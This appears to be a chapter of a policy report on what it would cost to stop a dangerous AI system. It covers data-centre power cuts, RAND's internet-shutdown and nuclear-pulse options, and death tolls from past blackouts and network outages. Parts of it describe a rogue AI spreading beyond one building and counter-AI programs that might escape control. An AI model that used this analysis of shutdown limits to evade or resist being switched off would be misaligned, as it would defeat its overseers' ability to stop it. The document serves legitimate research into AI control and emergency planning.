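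Rules like these protect households from shortages, and they would make it easier to disconnect data centres without cutting power to homes. But they would do little to stop an AI system. PJM's procedure is meant to free electricity for other people while the data centres keep running, and a site can comply fully by switching to its own generators.

Colgan and colleagues describe a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. They accept that officials might quickly override legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, so their finding doesn't mean that the law would stop a government from saving itself. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. A later set of recommendations for California addresses a small part of this gap. The recommendations would let state officials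 order an emergency shutdown and require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can perform one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Such a demonstration would help on the third rung but would not give anyone access to a locked generator yard.

### Shutting down the internet

If a dangerous system had spread around the world, closing one building would not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do on its own and at short notice if such a system posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. It does not consider local power cuts. Two of its three options, a global internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse, would do great damage to everyone else. The third, releasing specialised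 AI programs to compete with the rogue system or remove it, would be more precise, but nobody has built such programs and they might escape control themselves.

Vermeer lists industrial control systems in critical infrastructure, financial systems, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the systems and services that now rely on the internet. He expects that shutting it down without preparation would cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which functions fail and for how long.

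No single switch would shut down the internet, which consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of almost all of those carriers at once to make this happen, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

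The domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, looks like an easier target. Only twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so it might take a day after the root servers were switched off for most lookups to fail. People could then find a website only if they knew its numerical address. Vermeer calls the system a solution to a human problem, and doubts that its loss would greatly hinder a capable AI.

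The third method is to disconnect cables. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. A few exchanges carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, and Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20, along with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement, and private links and satellites would still remain. He thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be completed in time to be useful.

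A partial shutdown could do enormous harm to payments and public services while only slowing the AI system down. Even a complete shutdown would contain the system without removing it, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to organise their work. Vermeer argues against a shutdown as much because it might not work as because of the harm it would do, so it would be a poor choice even for a government prepared to accept the hardship.

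### An electromagnetic pulse

The most destructive option in Vermeer's paper is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, producing sudden high voltages in wires and other conductors. At its strongest, the fast part of the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy the small electronic components connected to it.

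A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding against the pulse. This reduces the field tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up about 50 volts indoors. Concrete and masonry provide less protection, but still a significant amount. Long wires collect more energy than short ones, and a slower part of the pulse might do catastrophic damage to power transmission. The pulse could therefore leave many of the chips inside a large data centre intact but wreck the grid outside. The result would be much the same as with the blacked-out substation, but over an area the size of a country.

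Vermeer estimates that the field from a single explosion would exceed 75 per cent of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses, and nobody knows how long.

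Vermeer names four conditions that must all hold for the pulse to make sense. It would have to damage the electronics it was aimed at, which nobody can establish without setting one off. The United States would need enough suitable warheads and missiles. The pulse would have to hurt the AI system more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it, since people also need computers, telephones and electricity. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from firing back when they saw American warheads explode above their territory. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold.

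On almost any estimate of the danger, the pulse would therefore do too much harm to be worth using. Vermeer suggests that where people can identify the machines, the authorities might instead cut the electricity to a cluster of data centres or to a region. They would need a way to stop the generators and a legal power that Colgan and colleagues think nobody can use quickly.

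## What long power cuts do to people

Storms, faults and sabotage have caused many long power cuts, and researchers have estimated how many people died in several of them. Those estimates are the best available evidence of how many people would die if a government cut off a region's electricity to stop an AI system, which no government has ever done.

The harm from a power cut builds gradually because much of what people need is already stored when the power fails. Phones are charged, water tanks are full, and freezers stay cold for a while. Most of the danger comes when these reserves run out.

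### From the first minute to the end of the first week

The German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment studied what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. In *What happens during a blackout*, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues describe the order in which things would fail.

Electric trains stop at once, trapping passengers in carriages and tunnels. Traffic lights go out, and the jams delay ambulances. Petrol stations can't pump fuel. Landline phones fail immediately. Mobile phones may hold their charge for a few days, but most masts overload within minutes because so many people try to call, and others stop when their short-lived backup power runs out. Battery-powered radios become one of the main ways of reaching the public.

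Water companies need electricity to pump water from the ground, treat it and distribute it. Most have enough stored water and emergency power for a few hours at best. After that, water reaches only places it can flow to downhill. People can't flush toilets, and firefighters run short of water just when households are cooking and lighting rooms with open flames.

After a day, far fewer cars are on the road because drivers cannot refuel. Farm generators usually run out of fuel at about the same time, and pigs and poultry kept in groups of several thousand often die within hours. Few food warehouses can run on emergency power for more than two days, and shop shelves are empty within days.

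Banks can keep making payments to one another by using emergency power or staff in a region that still has electricity. But their customers may be unable to buy food even with plenty of money in the bank, because card terminals and cash machines don't work. Customers also can't reach the bank by phone or online, and many branches that stay open at first close after a few days.

Hospitals run a reduced service on generators, but most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies shut within a day. Nursing homes and dialysis centres begin sending their patients to the hospitals, which cannot discharge many of their own because conditions outside are so bad. Insulin, blood products and dialysis fluids run short during the first week. By the end of that week, Petermann and colleagues expect very large numbers of people to be ill or dead unless medical staff and supplies arrive from elsewhere.

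Much of this harm would occur even though Germany has plenty of fuel. The law requires oil companies to hold large reserves, and tankers can fill up by gravity. But the authorities would struggle to find out which hospital was about to run out of diesel, or to get a tanker to it through blocked streets. The emergency services' radio network would not help for long. When the study came out in 2011, the network's old relay stations had backup power for four to eight hours, and the digital stations replacing them had enough for only two.

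The study is a careful thought experiment, and some parts are more reliable than others. Anyone can check how long a battery lasts or how much diesel a hospital stores, but it is much harder to know how people will behave. Petermann and colleagues say that researchers have hardly studied this. They call many common assumptions about panic and antisocial behaviour dubious, and expect some people to become aggressive and others to help their neighbours. Their warning that it would be almost impossible to prevent "a collapse of society as a whole" is therefore their judgement rather than a research finding.

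### How one failure causes the next

A hospital running out of diesel because the phones are dead is an example of a cascading failure. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models how such failures spread between two networks that depend on each other, using the example of a power network and the communication network that controls it.

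A small version with invented numbers shows how the model works. Six power stations, numbered 1 to 6, are connected in a line. Each station powers the computer with the same number, and that computer controls the station. The computers are also connected in a line, but in the order 4, 1, 5, 6, 2, 3. A station or computer works only while it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

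Suppose station 3 breaks down. This separates stations 1 and 2 from stations 4, 5 and 6. Stations 1 and 2 are the smaller group, so they stop. Computers 1, 2 and 3 then lose power. Computer 4 still has power, but its only connection ran through computer 1, so it can no longer control station 4. Station 4 stops as well, although nothing is wrong with it, leaving only stations 5 and 6 of the original six running.

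Buldyrev and colleagues solved the same problem for very large networks with random links. They removed a random share of one network, along with everything in the other that depended on it, and calculated what would still be working when the cascade ended. If each station or computer has k links on average, a single network keeps a large working core as long as more than 1/k of it survives the initial damage. For two networks that depend on each other, that share must exceed 2.4554/k. If k is 4, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent before its core disappears, but the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent.

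The interdependent pair also collapses much more suddenly than a single network, whose working core shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage increases. With k equal to 4, about 31 per cent of the pair's stations and computers still work just before the critical point, and practically none work just after it. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between gradual and abrupt failure.

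Well-connected hubs normally protect a network from random failures, because a random failure is unlikely to hit one of the few hubs. In the model, however, hubs make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected computer in the other. When that computer is cut off, the hub fails too.

These percentages do not apply to any real power grid. In the model, every power station depends on one computer and stops as soon as that computer fails. Real control rooms have batteries, and engineers can drive to a substation and operate it by hand. The model also does not include repairs or track time. It does show why backup power is worth more than it may seem to the person paying for it. A battery in a control room protects the computers, the power stations they control, and everyone those stations supply.

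### New York, August 2003

At about 4:10 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the power went out from New York City to Ontario, Canada. The outage affected 55 million people, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Most of New York City had no power for about a day, and a few areas had none for as long as four days.

The city attributed six deaths to the power cut, most of them from carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that builds up when people run generators or stoves indoors. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that about 90 people had died. The figures differ because the city looked for deaths that someone could trace to the power cut, while Anderson and Bell estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the power cut. They calculated the expected number for those two days from the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing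 for the weather, the season and the day of the week.

Deaths from accidents rose by 122 per cent and deaths from disease by 25 per cent. Disease still caused most of the excess deaths, because it kills far more people than accidents do on an ordinary day. Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* breaks the excess down into 12 deaths from accidents, 38 from heart and circulatory conditions, three from respiratory problems and 37 from other illnesses.

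A doctor who certifies a death from a heart attack has no particular reason to mention a power cut, but the August 2003 blackout in New York could have contributed to such deaths in many ways. Lifts stopped, and so did the pumps that supply water to buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. An elderly person on the twelfth floor might have had to carry water up the stairs in the heat. Most pharmacies were closed and ambulances were slow. Prezant, Clair and colleagues found in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout* that failed breathing equipment led to a significant rise in emergency calls and hospital visits.

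Anderson and Bell found no dip in deaths below the usual level soon after the power cut, as would be expected if some of the dead had been so ill that they would have died within days anyway. The risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. New York offers unusually good evidence of what a power cut does by itself, because no storm had damaged the city and the weather was very warm but fell short of a heatwave.

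### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33 in the afternoon, a cascading failure within a single network cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Investigators for the European grid operators traced it to voltage that had risen too high. Some power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage higher and made others disconnect. The cut lasted about ten hours and affected more than 50 million people.

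Officials confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Half were due to fires or to carbon monoxide from generators and heaters. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal.

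García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had already used Spain's official monitoring system to estimate 147 excess deaths over the same three days. The margin of error ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so chance could explain the whole increase. They also compared those three days with every other three-day period at that time of year, over six years. The outage ranked twelfth out of 162, so roughly one ordinary period in fourteen looks as bad.

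Two teams with different models arrived at similar figures, though both used the same country's deaths and neither figure is precise. Most of the increase came on the two days after the cut, and it was not detectable over the whole week. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they would have without the cut. They also point out that the later days, when everyone had power again, add random variation that could hide a real increase.

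If the figure of 167 deaths is right, deaths per head were about a third of New York's. The cut was shorter for most people and the weather was mild. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, found that power cuts had little effect on deaths there, so not every big city should expect a toll like New York's.

### Why the counts for Puerto Rico range from 64 to 4,645

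Hurricane Maria struck the US territory of Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and did about $90 billion of damage. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average household spent 84 of the next 102 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage.

In December the official death toll was 64. The territory's forensic institute had to confirm every death, so somebody had to take the body to San Juan, the capital, or an examiner had to travel to the body, over damaged roads. When a diabetic died because the insulin had spoiled, the death certificate might list only "diabetes". George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* found that many doctors had not been trained to fill in death certificates after a disaster, and that some avoided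 mentioning the hurricane for fear of legal liability.

Kishore and colleagues interviewed 3,299 randomly chosen households about who had died, instead of using death certificates. The households had lost 38 people out of about 9,500 since the hurricane, a rate 62 per cent higher than the official one for the same months of 2016. Applied to the whole island, that increase gave 4,645 excess deaths by the end of the year. Each death in the sample stood for more than 300 on the island, so a few more or fewer would have changed the estimate greatly. The margin of error ran from 793 to 8,498, but newspapers mostly printed 4,645.

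The survey also missed people who lived alone and died, because nobody was left in the household to interview. When Kishore and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimate rose to 5,740.

The George Washington University team, working for Puerto Rico's governor, used the records of all deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 to estimate 2,975 excess deaths, with a margin of error from 2,658 to 3,290. The government adopted this figure as the official toll, as Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) reported. The team had to allow for the roughly 8 per cent of the population who moved away in those months. With fewer residents, the island should have had fewer deaths, so even the same number as the year before would have suggested excess deaths.

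A simple comparison with the previous year's deaths doesn't account for the people who left after Hurricane Maria. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,650 more deaths between mid-September and the end of March than in the same months a year earlier. It also cites a review of all the estimates, which concluded that the toll was likely between 3,000 and 3,500 after accounting for the departures.

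The estimates differ much less than the headlines suggested. The figure of 64 covers only deaths that officials had individually confirmed, and the estimate of 1,650 was not adjusted for the fall in population. The estimate of 2,975 is well within the survey's wide range. It is the most reliable of the four because it is based on every registered death and adjusted for the people who had left.

### Separating the power cut from the weather

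Not all of those deaths can be blamed on the lack of electricity, because the hurricane also destroyed homes, blocked roads and flooded towns. In the survey, relatives attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care and nearly a tenth directly to the hurricane. Fourteen per cent of households had trouble getting medicines, and almost 10 per cent had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity. Cowan and colleagues found more deaths than the year before from heart disease, diabetes and sepsis but not from cancer, which fits a breakdown in everyday care better than injuries from the storm. The power cut was probably a major cause of that breakdown, but a working grid would not have saved a patient who could not reach a clinic because a bridge had been destroyed.

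When Hurricane Irma hit Florida, also in September 2017, some nursing homes lost power and others did not. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared their residents and found that deaths were about 25 per cent higher within a week in the homes that lost power, and about 10 per cent higher within a month. Because all the residents had been through the same hurricane, this comparison comes much closer than Puerto Rico's total to isolating the effect of the power cut, although the wind may have been worse where homes lost power.

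In Texas in February 2021, cold weather both caused the power cut and made it deadly. A winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment just as people were turning up their heating. To save the grid from total collapse, its operator ordered local companies to disconnect customers, and millions of people lost power, some for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from exposure to the cold, while an excess-death analysis by BuzzFeed News estimated about 700. The same power cut on a mild day in April would have killed far fewer people. When someone freezes in an unheated flat, the cold and the power cut cause the death together, and no statistical method can attribute it to just one of them.

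Berlin had a smaller power cut in January 2026, after saboteurs set fire to high-voltage cables in the south-west of the city. Tens of thousands of households had no electricity for days in freezing weather. The rest of Berlin still had power, so people could go to a friend's flat or an emergency shelter to get warm. People in a statewide cut might have nowhere warm within reach.

### Restarting a grid

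Most power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few that can start on their own, such as hydroelectric plants and small plants with diesel engines. They use the first plant to energise a power line, which supplies the electricity to start a second plant. They reconnect customers a district at a time, because supply and demand must stay in balance throughout. Engineers then join the separate areas once their alternating currents are in step, but a mistake at any stage can black out everything again.

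Restoring power is much easier when a neighbouring grid still works. In Spain, parts of the north and of Andalusia, where lines come in from France and Morocco, had power back by about five in the afternoon, well before much of the rest of the country. By seven the next morning, Spain's grid was meeting about 99 per cent of demand.

Spain restarted so quickly because almost nothing was broken. In Puerto Rico, crews had to rebuild lines across mountainous country. Large transformers, which change the voltage between the main power lines and local ones, can be the hardest parts to replace. They may weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build them to order, and a buyer may wait two years or more. Utilities keep few spares, if any. A utility can cope with losing one transformer by sending power along other lines, but losing dozens could leave some districts without a normal supply for a very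 long time.

Petermann and colleagues recommend preparing small local grids, preferably powered by renewable energy, that can run on their own when the main grid fails, so that hospitals and waterworks don't have to compete for diesel. They propose a pilot project to test whether such grids are practical and affordable.

People can live on what they have stored for the first few hours of a power cut, but after a few days they depend on deliveries from places that still have electricity. Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from the mainland, and people who could not manage were able to leave. This is probably the main reason its society survived 84 days without power, although Petermann and colleagues feared that a much shorter cut might destroy Germany's. If a whole continent lost power for a year, nobody nearby could help, and farmers would have to grow the next harvest without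 electricity.

### A year without electricity

No modern country has lost its whole electricity supply for a year, so everything written about such an outage is conjecture. Causing one would take something like a very severe solar storm, a successful attack on many grids at once, or the electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer considers.

David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and his colleagues have spent years working out how people might eat without electricity. Factories would soon stop making fertiliser and fuel, and tractors and irrigation pumps would stand idle. Harvests would shrink but not disappear. Denkenberger and his colleagues think most people could still be fed if they ate the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel, wasted less, farmed with hand tools and draught animals, and moved food on vehicles that burn wood gas. They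 also want backup radio networks to tell people how to do these things when the internet is down.

Whether it would work depends largely on preparation. There are not enough ploughs or trained oxen to feed eight billion people, and workshops would need months to make the ploughs. Denkenberger's calculations show that there could be enough food, but not that it would reach the people who needed it. He and his colleagues based the chances of success in their models largely on expert judgement, because there is no past case to measure.

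The most pessimistic estimate is that a long power cut would kill nine out of ten Americans within a year. It became widely known after a congressional hearing in 2008. A congressman described a novel in which this happens and asked William Graham, the chairman of a commission on electromagnetic pulses, whether it was realistic. Graham said nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people, then suggested that a basically rural economy might support about 30 million.

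This adds numbers to Samuel Butler's argument about steam, that the old methods still work but feed fewer people. It shows that the danger is real. As an estimate of deaths, however, it assumes that the power stays off everywhere, that no food arrives from abroad, and that a country with modern seeds, lorries and engineers can do no better than its ancestors did. It also leaves out stored grain. The figure originated in the plot of a novel and nobody has tested these assumptions, so it should not be treated as a forecast.

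### Cutting the power on purpose

The blackouts in New York and Spain suggest that cutting power to a big city or a country for a day could kill tens or hundreds of people. A government might accept those deaths to stop an AI system that threatened many more people. But a data centre with two days' diesel would still be running after a day, and by the time its fuel ran out, many hospitals could be running out too. To stop the AI system while keeping the hospitals supplied, the authorities would have to send tankers to the hospitals and keep fuel deliveries from reaching the data centre, and organise all this while most phones were dead.

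Officials would also be slow to find out how many people were dying. In New York, they attributed six of about 90 deaths to the power cut. In Puerto Rico, the offices that register deaths had no electricity for some time. In Spain, the system that monitors deaths stopped receiving reports for several days. A government deciding each evening whether to leave the power off would know about carbon monoxide poisonings and house fires, but very little about heart attacks.

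No government planned any of these cuts and warned people in advance. The Texas operator disconnected customers on purpose, but in an emergency, to save the grid. With two days' notice, hospitals could fill their tanks, families could store water and draw cash, and nurses could move patients who depend on electric breathing equipment to places with generators. Nobody would need to be in a lift or an underground train when the power went off. The government could choose a mild week and keep hospitals and waterworks connected where the wiring allowed. An orderly cut would also leave the transformers undamaged. Electricity companies in California already warn people before switching off lines in dry, windy weather to prevent wildfires, though these cuts cover limited areas and usually last no more than a few days.

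A planned cut could also turn out worse than an accidental one. The government might give no warning, because warning the public would also warn whoever controls the AI system, and perhaps the system itself. If it cut off the whole country, no neighbouring region would be left to send help. Repair crews, who reconnect people as fast as they can after a storm, would have to wait until somebody was sure that the AI system's machines were off, while people kept dying for lack of power.

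## What happens when networks and data centres fail

When a network or data centre fails but the electricity stays on, people usually still have light, heat and running water. They may be unable to call an ambulance, pay for food or open a patient's records, and health workers have blamed several deaths on such failures. These events resemble an AI shutdown more closely than a blackout does, because people's devices still have power and only the service they connect to has failed. However, none of the cases below involved an attempt to stop an AI system.

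### One faulty update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that watches business computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed the computers that installed it. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, report that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the effects were still widespread because many firms that run critical services use CrowdStrike, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports closed briefly.

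Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals. They used a system they had already built to detect attacks on hospitals, which checked every few hours whether their computers responded over the internet. After the update, 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could observe had disruptions. The team looked into 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 bore directly on patients, including access to records, scans and fetal monitors. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent were out for more than two days.

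These checks show only that a computer stopped responding. A hospital where nurses had switched smoothly to paper would look the same as one where nobody could look up a patient's allergies, so the study cannot measure how many people were harmed.

CrowdStrike broke millions of computers remotely and all at once, but somebody had to repair each one in person. Withdrawing an AI model should be easier to reverse, because it leaves customers' computers intact and the provider can switch the model back on.

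Recovery takes much longer after an attack. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article on the CrowdStrike incident, puts the average disruption at more than 24 days when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital onto its emergency procedures. Staff have to find out what the intruder changed before they can trust their machines again. If the intruder were an AI agent, they would still have to do this after somebody switched it off.

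### A missing address at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage in groups of data centres called regions. The most popular is in Northern Virginia, and InfoQ (2025) reports that a failure there on 19 and 20 October 2025 affected most of the region's services. The failure began when programs could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

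AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a program that keeps the database's network addresses up to date. AWS runs three copies of the program so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night one copy was unusually slow, and it overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists at that moment, deleted the list that had just come into use, and this removed every address for the database in that region. None of the three copies could repair the damage. Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours.

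The disruption lasted almost 12 more hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It then tried to reconnect to them all, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before it could finish, and it had to queue new ones. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the management system to clear the queues.

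During an Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage, customers' existing servers kept running, but customers could not start new ones for hours. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

Customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes from Virginia took longer than usual to reach them. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate users because a connected system sent it invalid information. Some customers of a data-analysis service had trouble signing in from every region because the service looked up their user groups in Virginia. Langdon Winner thought people would discover links like these only by doing without a technology for a while.

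A provider that switched off all its AI models could have the same trouble switching them back on. If thousands of customers' programs kept retrying their requests during an hour-long shutdown, restoring service might take much longer than an hour.

### A fire in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, a backup battery exploded at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were replacing it, and the fire burned for nearly 22 hours. It destroyed 96 government systems and stopped 551 others. Officials later raised the total number of affected systems from 647 to 709.

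Only 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server elsewhere that could take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. BEST Magazine, which covers the battery industry, quotes an interior ministry source as saying that 95 of the 96 had backup copies of their data. The exception was G-Drive, where each official could store up to 30 gigabytes of work files. The source said it was too large to back up, but its 858 terabytes would fit on 36 hard disks of 24 terabytes each, so cost or priorities seem a more likely explanation than size.

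After 13 days, engineers had restored 167 systems, about a quarter of the original total, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered*. By 23 October, nearly four weeks after the fire, 450 of the 709 were working, w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports. Backups saved the government from losing most of its records, but engineers still needed machines to restore the data to, whereas a standby server could have taken over on the first evening.

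Manual work filled some of the gaps. Travellers could not enter their accommodation address on their electronic arrival cards, so immigration officers took the addresses down at the counter until 29 September, according to *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (South Korea's Ministry of Justice, 2025). This worked because the officers were already at the counter and each address took little time. Doctors and laboratories across the country also lost the automated system for reporting infectious diseases, which is much harder to replace by hand.

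If a government closed a data centre to stop an AI system, the machines would be undamaged. Engineers could restart the other tenants' servers once it was safe, instead of rebuilding them.

### Afghanistan without phones

On 15 September 2025, the Taliban cut off fibre-optic internet in Afghanistan's Balkh province to "prevent vice", and extended the ban to other provinces over the next two days. At 5 p.m. on 29 September, they shut down the fibre network across the country. Mobile phones stopped working too, because they relied on it. The network came back two days later, and the authorities never gave an official reason for the nationwide shutdown.

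The United Nations mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, interviewed 111 people about what had happened, and its report *Out of reach* (2025) contains several accounts of deaths. At a district hospital in Laghman province, the ambulance had broken down and staff couldn't phone for another. A pregnant woman with severe bleeding waited for hours while somebody travelled to the provincial centre with a message, and her baby died. A health worker in Zabul said three children died because the hospital could not ask their families to bring blood. A doctor in Badghis said five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short of staff and could not call in more doctors. An aid organisation reported that at least two elderly people died during delays at the Pakistani border.

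These individual accounts add up to at least 11 deaths, but they are not a national count. Some of the malnourished children might have died anyway. But a hospital that normally received dozens of emergency calls a day received none, so people may have died at home without any health worker hearing about it.

In all the hospital deaths in these accounts, staff could not get messages through. Shutting down an AI model would leave the phones working, so it would not cause deaths this way. Shutting down the whole internet, which Vermeer examined for RAND, might well cause such deaths wherever phone calls use the same cables.

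Almost all banks closed, and cash machines stopped working. It was the end of the month, so some people's wages came late. Families abroad could not send money to relatives in hospital. All flights from Kabul on 30 September were cancelled, according to The New Arab's *UN calls for Taliban to restore internet as Afghanistan goes dark*. At one crossing from Iran, hundreds of lorries waited because customs officers could not process their papers.

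Aid workers at the Pakistani border ran out of cash for people returning to Afghanistan, and the camps filled with families waiting for it. In an area recently hit by an earthquake, rain flooded some of the survivors' tents. Aid workers there could not reach their headquarters for help, and the people in those tents had nowhere to sleep for two days.

Afghans also found substitutes. Police sent messages by motorcycle and high-frequency radio, and traders near the border bought Iranian SIM cards. A woman who sold milk, cheese and yogurt took taxis to her shopkeepers instead of phoning them, and broke even over those two days.

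Some of the harm was avoidable even with the network off. UN News' *Taliban internet blackout leaves Afghans in limbo while needs surge* (2025) reports that UN officials were asking for a waiver to reconnect aid teams while the shutdown was under way. Earlier in the month, authorities in some provinces had made such exceptions for banks, UN offices and others. The authorities gave the public no warning of the shutdown, and rumours spread of a coup and of American troops landing at Bagram airport. A government that shut down a network to stop an AI system could arrange the exceptions and warnings beforehand, as with a planned power cut.

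### What Iran's shutdown cost

Iran cut its people off from the global internet for much longer. It did so during mass protests in January 2026, and again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) reports that the second shutdown lasted 88 days. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* reports that traffic stayed below 1 per cent of its earlier level until the government began to relax the restrictions in late May. Iranians could still use domestic messaging apps, although many worried about their privacy.

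Businesses that reach their customers through Instagram cannot easily replace it with a domestic messaging app. In *Iranian businesses buckle under strain of record internet shutdown*, Motevalli interviewed the owner of a Tehran clothing firm with 50 to 60 employees. The owner had lost 80 to 90 per cent of his marketing channels, and he blamed the country's job losses mainly on "the digital siege, not the bombs". An official of the chamber of commerce in Tehran spoke of a "huge wave" of unemployment but gave no figures.

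The best-known estimates of the cost come from NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access. It put the loss at $1.8 billion after 48 days, according to Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026), and at more than $2.6 billion after about 70. Calculators for internet shutdowns generally work along these lines:

cost = G × s × d

Here G is what the economy produces in a day, s is the share of it that stops without the internet, and d is the length of the shutdown in days. If a country produces $1 billion a day and 4 per cent of that stops, a shutdown costs $40 million a day, or $400 million over ten days. Both of NetBlocks' figures for Iran work out at about $37 million a day, which suggests that NetBlocks multiplied a roughly constant daily loss by the number of days. That is about 41 cents a day for each of Iran's 90 million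 people.

The estimate's accuracy depends on s, which nobody can observe directly. Afshin Kolahi, speaking at Iran's chamber of commerce, put the direct loss at $30–40 million a day and the indirect loss at a further $70–80 million, according to Son Mühür's *İran’da internet kesintisi ekonomiyi vurdu*. Including the indirect loss roughly triples the total. The same article quotes an Iranian official's January estimate of $34.5 million a day, and a financial newspaper in Tehran put the total loss at almost $2.5 billion, close to NetBlocks' figure. This agreement is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because the estimates may all rest on similar assumptions about how much of the economy is online.

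The assumption of a constant daily loss is also unrealistic. In the first few days, a shopper who can't order a coat may order it the following week, so the calculator counts a delayed sale as a lost one. After two months, some shops have used up their savings and closed for good. The calculator leaves out the sales they lose after the internet returns. The method therefore probably overstates the cost of short shutdowns and understates the cost of long ones.

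Iran was also at war. Air strikes damaged the data centre that hosted the clothing firm's website, taking the site down for several days. A calculator that only counts days offline would include that outage in the cost of the government's ban. People also bought fewer clothes because of rising prices and the bombing.

A calculator based on economic output does not measure deaths or suffering. Afghanistan's economy is so small that this method would estimate a low cost for its 48-hour shutdown, regardless of how it affected hospitals.

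### Drone strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. AWS warned that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* described an internal AWS document, according to which 14 server racks in one of the buildings were out of action and five more were affected. Water from firefighting had got inside, and the cooling had failed.

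AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can stand in for one another. The UAE region had three and lost two at the same time. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this made backup plans useless if they assumed only one zone would fail.

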